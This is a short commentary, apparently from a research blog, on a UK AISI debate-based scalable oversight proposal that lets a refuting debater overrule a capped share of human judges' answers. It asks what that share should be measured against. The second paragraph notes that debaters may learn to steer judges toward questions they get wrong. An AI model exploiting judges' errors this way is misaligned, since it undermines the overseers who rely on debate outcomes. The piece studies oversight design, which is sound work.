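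UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests a way to allow for human mistakes without knowing where they are. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. If people give wrong answers to no more than, say, 2% of questions, Bob may overrule their answers to 2% of questions of his choice. A saved copy of Bob decides which ones, so he can't change his policy during the debate. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins only if her argument would survive that many errors.

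It is unclear what the 2% should be a share of. If it is a share of all the questions people normally face, every question in one debate about a bridge might fit within the 2%, and Bob could overrule them all, even when Alice is right. If it is a share of the questions that trained debaters put to people, Bob's power is limited. But debaters may have learned to steer toward the questions people get wrong, in which case 2% would be too low.

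It is also hard to measure how often people are wrong about questions that have no answer key. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to raise Bob's allowance until debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly. That would set the limit by how much caution developers can tolerate, even if judges make more mistakes than the limit allows for.
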